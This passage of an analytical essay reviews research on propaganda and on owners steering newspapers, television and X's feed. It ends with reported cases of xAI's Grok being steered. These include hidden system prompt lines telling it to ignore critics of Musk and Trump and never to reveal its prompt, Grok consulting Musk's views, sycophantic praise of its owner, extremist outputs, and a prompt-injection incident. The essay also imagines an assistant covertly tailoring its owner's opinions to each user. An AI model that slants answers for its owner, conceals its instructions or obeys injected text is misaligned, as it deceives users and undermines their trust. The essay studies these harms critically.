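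Whether this counts as backfire depends on the intended audience. RTS was broadcasting to Serbs, and nearly all of its listeners were in Serbia. If the broadcasts made them prouder of their country, they succeeded, and the Croatian votes were a side effect of the signal also reaching Croatia, one that RTS's managers may never have known about.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The crudest propaganda of all was broadcast in Rwanda, and its audience included the people it was meant for. From 1993 the station RTLM broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority between popular songs and jokes. It was formally private but had close ties to Hutu extremists in the government. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, while RTLM's presenters urged them on.

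Rwanda is hilly, so radio reception varied a great deal over short distances. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used prosecution records to compare how many people took part in the genocide in villages with better and worse reception. More people took part where RTLM came in clearly, both in the militias and among civilians. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, about a tenth of the total.

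RTLM's broadcasts increased militia violence both in villages with reception and in neighbouring villages, and these spillovers accounted for more militia violence than the direct effect did. The station therefore probably did more than persuade individual listeners to hate Tutsi. People deciding whether to join a militia care whether others are joining and whether the authorities approve. They can judge both from a broadcast that everyone knows everyone else has heard, even a crude one. If someone openly calls for killing and isn't punished, that is fairly good evidence that the killers won't be punished either.

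A field experiment after the genocide supports the idea that radio can change what people think is acceptable without changing what they believe. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) had groups of Rwandans listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama changed listeners' sense of how people around them behave and ought to behave, and some of their own behaviour, but had little effect on their personal beliefs. The drama was a peaceful message from a charity, so the experiment can only show that the mechanism exists.

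Scholars who have interviewed perpetrators are more doubtful about RTLM's importance. Straus (2007), in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, found that men who had taken part mostly described being recruited face to face, by local leaders and by other men who came to the door. He concluded that radio had some effect on the violence but could not be its main cause. This is more compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's finding than it first appears. If RTLM accounts for a tenth of the violence, the rest had other causes. The station could also have acted indirectly, since a man recruited at his door by a neighbour who had been listening to RTLM would still describe being recruited face to face.

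*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) more directly criticises the use of signal availability to measure who was exposed to the broadcasts. Random errors in a map of signal coverage would usually make the station's effect look smaller than it was, so by themselves they don't undermine the finding. Errors that follow the terrain are a bigger problem, because the hills that blocked the signal may also have slowed the militias' trucks. Villages without reception would then have seen less killing even if the broadcasts had no effect. Adjusting for altitude and distance to roads reduces this problem but can't account for every relevant difference in terrain. The one-tenth figure is best read as a credible but very uncertain estimate of a contribution that was probably real.

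Germany and Rwanda are the strongest evidence that crude propaganda can work. In both countries, many listeners were already hostile to the people the broadcasts attacked, and the state rewarded those who acted on the message. Advertisers and foreign governments usually have neither advantage.

### Viewers who switched off Chávez

Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's president from 1999 to 2013, could order every over-the-air television channel to carry his speeches at once, often without notice and sometimes for hours. These broadcasts were called *cadenas*, or chains. A Venezuelan watching a soap opera on an opposition channel would suddenly see the president instead, and could not avoid him by switching to another over-the-air channel.

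In *The Limits of Propaganda*, Knight and Tribin (2019) used detailed television ratings to show that many viewers stopped watching when the government's speeches came on. Viewership fell more on opposition channels than on pro-government ones. Households with cable could avoid the speeches most easily, because cable channels did not have to carry them, while those without cable could only turn off the television.

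The compulsory speeches mostly reached people who were content to hear them, which limits both how many opponents a president can win over and how many he can annoy. In an experiment, a hostile viewer sits through three minutes of propaganda and reports that she is furious, but at home she would have switched to a film on cable after ten seconds. Experiments with captive audiences may therefore exaggerate backfire as well as persuasion. Viewers who switch away may still resent the interruption, though, and ratings don't measure what they think of the president.

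When the government went further and removed a channel, the effect depended on which other channels viewers could receive. In 2007 it refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a popular opposition channel, and replaced it with a pro-government station. In *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (2019), Knight and Tribin found that many viewers switched to Globovisión, the remaining opposition channel, instead of watching the replacement. They also found that Chávez lost support in places that could receive Globovisión compared with places that couldn't. The closure was hard to hide, and RCTV's former viewers could hear about it on Globovisión.

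Most people leave state television gradually. In the mid-2010s, 87 percent of Russians in a regular poll named television as a source of news, according to figures collected by Re: Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics. In 2020 and 2021, 63 to 65 percent did. The share who always kept a television on at home rose from 40 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2015, around the annexation of Crimea, and fell to 30 percent in the 2020s. Online news grew over the same years, so Russians may have been switching to their phones rather than rejecting television's politics. Either way, the state had to reach them online, where it has more competition.

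### East Germans with two sets of news

Most East Germans could watch West German television, and by the 1980s the authorities had largely stopped trying to prevent it. In the late summer of 1989, thousands of East Germans were escaping to the West through Hungary. East German news hid or distorted the story, while West German news covered it every evening.

Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, combined weekly surveys of what East Germans thought of state television with a daily record of what West German news reported. Viewers turned against the state's coverage when they could compare it with Western reports and see that it was false. Viewers who had no other report to compare it with lacked this reason to object, even if they were suspicious.

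People can see through propaganda in different ways. A reader can tell that a silly poem is ridiculous just by reading it. The East German reports may have been sober in tone, but viewers could tell they were misleading because another channel showed pictures of the trains and the border crossings. A more polished style would not have helped. In that situation, a government can gain by admitting bad news that people will hear anyway.

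A rival source doesn't always hurt a dictatorship, though. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal didn't reach. Just before the crisis, the people with Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. They apparently used it mainly for entertainment, which made the system easier to put up with. The two studies measured different things at different times. For years Western television took people's minds off politics, and then one summer it covered a story that East Germans badly wanted to follow and that their own government was lying about.

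Access to other sources is, on its own, a weak predictor of whether people will check what their government says. They also need a reason to check and an event to check it against.

### A captured station in Mali

Soldiers who seized power in Mali in March 2012 took over the state broadcaster the same day, and the station then carried the junta's version of events. After the coup, Bleck and Michelitch (2017), in *Capturing the Airwaves, Capturing the Nation?*, distributed radios at random in remote villages and compared people who received one with people who didn't. Because of the random assignment, their comparison didn't depend on differences in reception caused by hills.

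Radio strengthened the villagers' attachment to the nation at a time when rebels had taken the north of the country. But it did not make them like the junta more, even though they had few other sources of news. The Chinese television dramas also strengthened national feeling without improving opinions of the government.

The radios gave people something useful as well as something political, and a few months of listening is a short test. Still, Mali is a reason not to treat rival sources as the only check on a captured broadcaster. Even without a second station, villagers could judge the new government by whether soldiers had protected them.

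### Why reception studies say little about style

None of these studies shows what would have happened if the same government had made the same case more subtly. A signal carries sober bulletins as well as lies and songs. Comparing villages with and without it measures the combined effect of all these broadcasts and of listening less to other stations. In Croatian villages with Serbian reception, for example, people listened to Croatian radio less often, though DellaVigna and colleagues found that this was probably not the main reason for the change in votes.

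The German reversal comes close to an experiment on content, but the change in 1933 was in which side the broadcasts supported. Nobody has shown that the tone of the new broadcasts made them more or less persuasive than calmer Nazi broadcasts would have been. In the Vukovar experiment, RTS and B92 differed in tone, but also in politics and in whether the songs celebrated a man accused of war crimes.

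Places without a signal are also imperfect comparisons, because their residents know people in places with one. When Croatian villagers pass on what they heard on the radio, people outside the signal's range react to it too, so the measured difference between areas with and without a signal understates the radio's effect. In Rwanda, such contact also spread the violence, and a study that ignored it would have missed most of RTLM's effect on the militias.

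Even a station that changed its style but kept its position and audience might not show the effect of style, because governments tend to overhaul their propaganda during a crisis, when much else is changing.

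## How owners' steering of newspapers, television and a social network worked

When a private owner changes the politics of one newspaper or station, most other media stay the same, so researchers can often see the effect more clearly than when a government overhauls its propaganda in a crisis. Private owners are also a closer precedent for AI companies than states are because, like AI companies, they can't jail anyone and they lose money when customers leave.

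### The Sun changes sides

The Sun, Britain's best-selling newspaper, stridently supported the Conservatives until 1997. Just after the Conservative prime minister, John Major, called that year's election, the paper endorsed Labour's Tony Blair on its front page. According to published accounts, its owner, Rupert Murdoch, dictated the switch, reportedly in part because Blair had offered him friendly regulation. Three smaller papers that had not recently supported Labour also endorsed the party.

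Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, used a survey that interviewed the same people four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the 1997 election. They compared 211 voters who were reading one of the four papers before the switch with 1,382 who read other papers or none. From the 1992 election to the 1997 election, Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent among the readers and from 32.2 to 43.0 percent among everyone else, so the rise was 8.6 points larger among the readers. After adjusting for earlier political views, class and other differences, estimates of this gap range from 9.6 to 14 points.

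If the readers had followed the general trend, 49.7 percent of them would have voted Labour. The papers raised that share by 8.6 percentage points, which means they persuaded about 17 percent of the remaining 50.3 percent. The persuasion rate for Serbian radio in Croatia was about 4 percent, and the broadcasts moved voters toward the side they opposed.

People's tendency to choose newspapers that suit their politics can't easily explain this result, because the readers' extra movement toward Labour appeared only after the papers switched. Another 120 people had given up these papers before 1996, and they moved toward Labour slightly less than other voters did. The sample is small, though, and the effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points.

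The campaign was overt, and the owner behind it had business interests at stake, but it still worked. On election day The Sun printed a photograph of Blair under the headline "IT MUST BE YOU".

### Why a surprising endorsement counts for more

The Sun's endorsement may have been persuasive because it was unexpected. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009) tested this idea on American newspapers, using a version of the discounting model in which readers allow for a source's known slant.

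In their model, a newspaper learns something about how good the Democratic candidate is compared with the Republican, though its information is imperfect. It endorses the Democrat if what it learns is favourable enough to pass a threshold $p$, which is high for a right-leaning paper and low for a left-leaning one. Readers don't see the paper's information, but they know its threshold, so they can work out what an endorsement implies. The weight they should give it is

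$$\lambda_D = \frac{\phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} \qquad \lambda_R = \frac{\phi(p)}{\Phi(p)}$$

for a Democratic and a Republican endorsement respectively. Here $\phi(p)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $p$, and $\Phi(p)$ is the share of the curve to the left of $p$. Each denominator is the chance that the paper makes that endorsement, so the less likely an endorsement was, the more it tells readers.

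Chiang and Knight estimated that in 2000 the New York Times had only a 10 percent chance of endorsing George W. Bush, according to Nieman Lab's *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008). The Dallas Morning News had a 17 percent chance of endorsing Al Gore, Nieman Lab adds. Putting those figures into the formula gives these weights:

| Newspaper | Chance of endorsing Gore | Weight if it endorses Gore | Weight if it endorses Bush |
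|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| An evenly balanced paper | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | 1.49 | 0.30 |

The New York Times endorsed Gore, as expected. An endorsement of Bush would have been nine times as informative to readers.

To test the model, Chiang and Knight used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns that asked people what newspaper they read and how they planned to vote. They estimated each paper's leaning partly from its ownership and its readers' views before the endorsement. They compared people interviewed after their paper's endorsement with similar readers interviewed before it, so that people's tendency to choose like-minded papers wouldn't distort the result.

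Newspaper endorsements moved readers toward the endorsed candidate, and more so when they went against the paper's leaning. Expected endorsements changed less than 1 percent of voters' preferences and surprising ones up to 3 percent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). Endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no influence. Moderate voters and people who relied less on television for news responded more than others.

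These results fit the discounting model, but the test relied on statistical estimates of each paper's leaning rather than on what readers thought it was. A paper that breaks with its usual party may also argue its case unusually well, which would persuade even a reader who had never noticed its politics.

An owner can't surprise readers with an endorsement very often. The Sun kept supporting Labour until the 2010 election, and after 1997 its endorsements were no longer much of a surprise. Its 1997 endorsement also had an effect several times larger than that of surprising American endorsements, probably in part because the Sun changed its news coverage along with its editorial line. Ladd and Lenz couldn't separate the effects of these two changes.

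### Politics picked up on the way to the football

In April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. The Sun falsely blamed the supporters for the disaster and accused some of robbing the dead. People across Merseyside, the county that includes Liverpool, stopped buying the paper, and more than thirty years later most newsagents there still wouldn't sell it.

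The Sun was also Britain's most widely read newspaper opposed to European integration. In a sample of editorials on the subject from 1996 to 2016, 92 percent of The Sun's were negative, compared with 10 percent of those in its rival, the Daily Mirror. Because the boycott had nothing to do with Europe, *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Foos and Bischof, 2022) used it to estimate how The Sun's campaign had affected its readers' views.

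In annual surveys, the share of people in Merseyside who read The Sun fell from 18 to 7 percent after Hillsborough, while it didn't change elsewhere in northern England. Foos and Bischof's preferred estimate is that support for leaving the European Union fell by 11 points in Merseyside relative to the rest of the north, and their other estimates range from 7 to 17 points. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's leave vote was 8 or 9 points lower than they would have expected from the 1975 referendum and the trend in the rest of the north.

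These effects are suspiciously large, though their direction is easier to believe. Readership fell by only 11 points, so if The Sun influenced only its regular readers, almost everyone who gave it up must have stopped supporting withdrawal. Some of the effect may have come through people who read someone else's copy, since The Sun sold about 3.6 million copies a day but had around 10 million readers. Other people may have heard its stories from friends. Merseyside also had only 908 respondents over two decades, and the true effect could easily be half the estimate. Extra European funding is an unlikely explanation because it began in 1994, after most of the change.

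Many people bought The Sun for its sport and celebrity pages and came across its views on Europe while reading it. Foos and Bischof cite research suggesting that such readers are easier to persuade than people who seek out political news. The Sun lost its readers in Merseyside because it printed an outrageous falsehood about people they knew, not because of its slant on Europe, but it still lost its influence over their views on Europe. An owner whose paper covers one subject crudely can therefore lose influence on all the others.

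### Local news with a new owner

American viewers barely reacted when Sinclair Broadcast Group, the largest owner of local television stations, bought a smaller chain in September 2017. According to The Emory Wheel, the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that coverage became more conservative and more focused on national politics after Sinclair bought a station. They analysed transcripts from 743 stations and compared the ten purchased stations that produced their own news with competitors in the same areas, before and after the sale.

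The purchased stations gave about 3 percentage points more of their time to national politics, a quarter more than usual, and about 1.5 points less to local politics. Their language moved to the right by about one standard deviation across stations, measured by its similarity to the speech of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

Each news programme lost roughly 600 households, or 2.5 percent of a typical audience, and even that could have been chance. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors. That may be because viewers leave gradually or because Sinclair tends to buy weak stations. People also watch local news for the weather, sport and crime, which a new owner may hardly change.

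Politics may not have been Sinclair's only motive. Making one segment and running it in every city is cheaper than paying reporters in each, and the stations it bought gave more time even to scandals involving President Trump.

Martin and McCrain didn't measure whether viewers changed their minds, but the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, suggests that some would. Fox reached some towns' cable systems before others, and the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan report in *The Political Impact of Media Bias* that its arrival increased the Republican vote. *Does the Media Matter?*, by Gerber et al., puts the increase at about half a percentage point in the 2000 presidential election. Because only a modest share of people watched the channel, that small average implies that Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers, according to Chiang and Knight's summary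 of the estimates.

In an experiment, Gerber and his co-authors gave people in Virginia free newspaper subscriptions before the 2005 election for governor. Receiving the Washington Post made people 8 percentage points more likely to vote for the Democrat. The Washington Times seemed to help the Democrat too, despite its conservative slant. Neither paper changed the opinions people gave in a survey.

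### Italians with a remote control

Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's main private television channels, and as prime minister he also had influence over the public ones. When public television news moved to the right under his government, some viewers switched news programs. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that this switching offset only part of the rightward shift in content.

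Italy's regions switched from analogue to digital television on different dates between 2008 and 2012, and each switch increased the number of free channels about tenfold. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) used the staggered dates to compare places with and without the new channels. Berlusconi's coalition lost between 5.5 and 7.5 points of vote share where people had switched to digital, and it lost more in towns with older and less educated voters. Part of the drop came from his former supporters who did not vote.

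Italians had known for years that Silvio Berlusconi controlled their television. If they had fully allowed for its slant, he shouldn't have lost so many votes when they got other channels. This seems to conflict with Chiang and Knight's findings on newspaper endorsements, but an endorsement is a single, labeled statement that readers who know the paper can easily discount. Years of news that leaves things out are much harder to discount, because viewers don't know what is missing.

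### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts and reordered the posts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological feed before it began.

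The table compares people who had to change feeds with people who stayed on the same one. The figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

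All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching it on moved opinion to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

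Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the team hadn't expected the effect to go so clearly in one direction. Their explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. After seven weeks, even the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. Long-standing users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already, and kept seeing their posts after it was switched off.

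That is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithmic feed switched on and then off again. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the default, so they may react differently from other users. The timing may matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but would have increased it in about a third of months.

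The experiment doesn't show that Elon Musk, who owns X, ordered the tilt. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, but the algorithm also favoured popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. A company that only wanted to keep people scrolling might have ended up with the same tilt. Twitter's algorithm already leaned this way before Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a test that kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The 2023 experiment also took place about a year before Musk endorsed Donald Trump.

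An owner could use a feed this way on purpose. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how they felt about the opposing party. Showing intent at X itself would require internal documents or a code change that did nothing for engagement.

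### What owners lost and what they gained

An owner can lose a small part of an audience and keep most of their influence. Suppose a channel with 1,000 viewers would persuade 4 percent of them, or 40 people. If its slant drives away 2.5 percent of viewers, as at the Sinclair stations, it still persuades 39 of the remaining 975. The loss is probably even smaller, since the viewers who leave are likely the hardest to persuade.

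The British newspapers lost more readers than that. Between 1996 and 1997, 12 percent of former Conservative voters who read one of the switching papers moved to a Conservative paper, while 4 percent of former Labour voters moved to a different Labour paper. But Ladd and Lenz counted everyone who read the papers before the switch, so their 8.6-point estimate includes those who left.

Owners who lost customers therefore lost money but usually little influence. At X there was no sign of even a financial loss, because the algorithm that moved opinion to the right also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The exception was Merseyside, where an owner lost much influence as well as customers after his paper insulted a whole city.

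### How an assistant differs from a newspaper

The boycott of The Sun lasted because people buy newspapers in public. Some Merseyside newsagents stopped stocking it after customers complained, and one reported people throwing things. Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so people can keep using one their neighbours disapprove of without anybody knowing.

An assistant can also give different answers to different users. The New York Times couldn't endorse Bush to its Democratic readers and Gore to its Republican ones, although each endorsement would have carried more weight if it seemed to come from an unlikely source. An assistant that can guess users' politics could present its owner's opinion to each of them as a reluctant concession from their own side.

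An assistant answers what users ask, so its owner has less control over the subject. The Sun could put Europe in front of people who wanted the football results, Sinclair could add national politics to the local news, and X can insert posts that nobody asked for. An assistant that raised subjects users hadn't asked about would be intruding, as Grok did with its answers about South Africa. If people are easier to persuade when they come across politics by accident, this is a disadvantage for the owner. An assistant also doesn't leave users following activist accounts, so its influence may fade faster than X's.

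Finally, critics can't all read the same output from an assistant, as they can with a newspaper's front page. The website Deadspin embarrassed Sinclair by compiling clips of the company's anchors in different cities reading the same script, and anyone could check the clips against the broadcasts. A user who sees only her own conversations can't make that comparison.

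## Steered assistants in public use: Grok and the Chinese models

Grok is a partial exception, because much of what it writes is public. Anyone on X can tag it in a post, and its reply appears underneath, where others can read it, copy it and make fun of it. This is one reason most known cases of an owner steering an assistant involve Grok.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. They also sampled 41,735 exchanges from mid-August to mid-November and used another AI model to sort them by purpose. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders. About half the exchanges were requests for information, 21.7 percent asked Grok to check a fact, and 12.8 percent asked for its opinion or advice. Grok replied to 62 percent of the posts that called on it, so if that week was typical, it answered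 about 950,000 requests for fact-checks and 560,000 for opinions or advice a week.

People often ask for a fact-check during an argument to find out which side is right. An owner who wanted influence would therefore probably gain more by slanting the fact-checks than the opinions, which users may already expect to be slanted. But half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days, so a slanted answer is likely to become known only if it is common or ridiculous enough for somebody to share.

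### An instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left accessible, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

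Babuschkin took this as a sign that open prompts work. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display it, and that xAI's reviewers had missed the change before a larger update. The instruction's existence is therefore proven, but we have only xAI's account of who wanted it.

It was also one of the subtler instructions anyone has found in Grok. An answer that left out Musk's critics would have looked much like any other, so being able to read the instruction helped users detect the steering.

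By April, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have adjusted the model in some other way. When somebody asked for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Routine retraining might also have softened the answers, and this time outsiders had no line in a prompt to show them the cause.

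### South Africa, the Holocaust and the climate

xAI dated the unauthorized change behind the "white genocide" answers to about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the answers the same day. Users had noticed them too, and xAI fixed the problem within a few hours, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports.

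Two days later the company said someone had bypassed its review process but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The instruction may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed, suggesting that somebody might have manipulated it for political reasons. A copy of the temporary prompt included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggested that Grok may have applied this to the Holocaust. This is only a plausible explanation, because the copy came from Grok itself and models sometimes output instructions they were never given.

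Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who had tested AI models for years, noticed a subtler change in Grok that month. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that when he asked whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet, Grok cited the findings of American government scientists and then countered them with claims from people who play down the risk. Dessler said that earlier versions hadn't done this. ChatGPT and Gemini simply answered yes.

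When a reporter asked the same question, Grok replied that the urgency "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". Someone who hadn't seen its earlier answers could easily have taken this for balance. Grok also wrote that climate change endangers people and vulnerable species more immediately than the planet, which many scientists would accept. Nobody has shown that Grok was given an instruction about climate. Grok wrote that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence, and the company did not comment.

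### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, after Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the first weekend of July, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

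Users noticed a change almost immediately. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in one answer, Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". This resembled ordinary party propaganda, but it was soon overshadowed. On 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

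xAI later blamed different instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated and reinforced the extremism in users' posts.

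In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI had promised to publish its prompts after the May incident, but anyone who relied on them would have missed an instruction that the company itself held responsible. Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the published copies by hand, and recommended automating the process.

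xAI had deliberately made Grok more provocative, but presumably nobody there wanted it to praise Hitler. The episode is better evidence that instructions about tone can have unexpected effects than that crude propaganda fails.

### Why did Grok look up Musk's opinions?

xAI introduced Grok 4 on Wednesday, 9 July. By Friday, several users had seen it search for Musk's posts before answering political questions, and xAI had not replied to the Associated Press, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports. In a video by the researcher Jeremy Howard, the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared while Grok worked on a question about Israel and Palestine. It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering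 sensitive questions*.

Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the searches. He got Grok to print its system prompt, which instructed it to look for sources representing all sides. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked for Grok's own view, it searched for its previous statements and answered "Palestine".

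Willison guessed that when someone asks Grok for an opinion, it often infers from xAI's ownership that it should check what Musk thinks. xAI gave much the same explanation. By 13 July the company had added a note to the prompt saying that it did not want this behaviour and was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). Two days later, Willison reported a new line telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from Musk's stated beliefs.

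eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It mentions a July instruction to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but no such line appears in the prompt that Willison obtained. It also blames the antisemitic posts on a rogue employee, which contradicts xAI's statement, so its account is hard to rely on. Even without such an instruction, someone at xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk during training, or the model could have learned to agree with him without anyone planning it. Either way, Grok might have given users Musk's opinion when they asked for its own.

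### What the New York Times found

The best evidence of a quieter tilt comes from the New York Times, which compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under different system prompts. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters recreated Grok's older behaviour by giving it the prompts xAI had used at various times. The prompts are therefore the most likely cause of the differences, although the method can't reproduce any changes xAI made to the model itself.

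By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on social issues, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. A business version that ran without xAI's instructions was much more neutral, with answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the instructions accounted for much of the tilt in the public version.

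One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say without "neutral statistics" when given the May prompt, but with the early July prompt it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. Musk had objected to a statement about how deadly the violence was, whereas the new answer was about the number of incidents. A reader could get the opposite impression of which side was more dangerous without noticing that the measure had changed.

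xAI had trouble controlling how far the answers moved. Its first correction after the antisemitic posts sent them sharply to the left, and another reversed this within days. On 8 July, Grok wrote that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

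This difficulty is unsurprising, because an instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on taxes or abortion. The model has to infer one from its training, and may draw different conclusions on different subjects. "It's not that easy to control," Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times.

Changing a single answer seems to be easier. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's frequent concerns (WBUR, 2025; eWeek).

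What xAI changed that night isn't public, but Musk's complaint links the owner's wishes to the new answer more directly than anything in the other cases. Someone who asked the question the next day would have had little reason to suspect the answer, since many people worry about falling birth rates.

### Grok's praise of Musk

In November 2025, a few days after an update to Grok 4.1, Grok began ranking Musk above everyone else at almost everything. Its answers described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein, and a better communist than Joseph Stalin. Users on X shared the answers, many of which later disappeared from the site, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025).

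Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok into saying absurd things about him. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that some of the prompts were straightforward, such as asking who was the greatest person in modern history. xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

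Users were certainly goading Grok by the end, because they had discovered that it would declare Musk the winner of any contest they could think of. That explains the strange questions, but not why the answers so consistently favoured him. The favouritism could have come from a hidden instruction, from training that made Grok too positive about its owner, or from exposure to a great deal of praise for Musk on X, and the evidence doesn't show which.

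Unlike the Syrians who had to repeat extravagant praise of Hafiz al-Asad, users on X were free to laugh at Grok's praise of Musk, and they made a game of using it to mock him.

### Grok in 2026

In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok itself attributed this to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant text that a model mistakes for instructions. If that is right, users were steering Grok against its owner.

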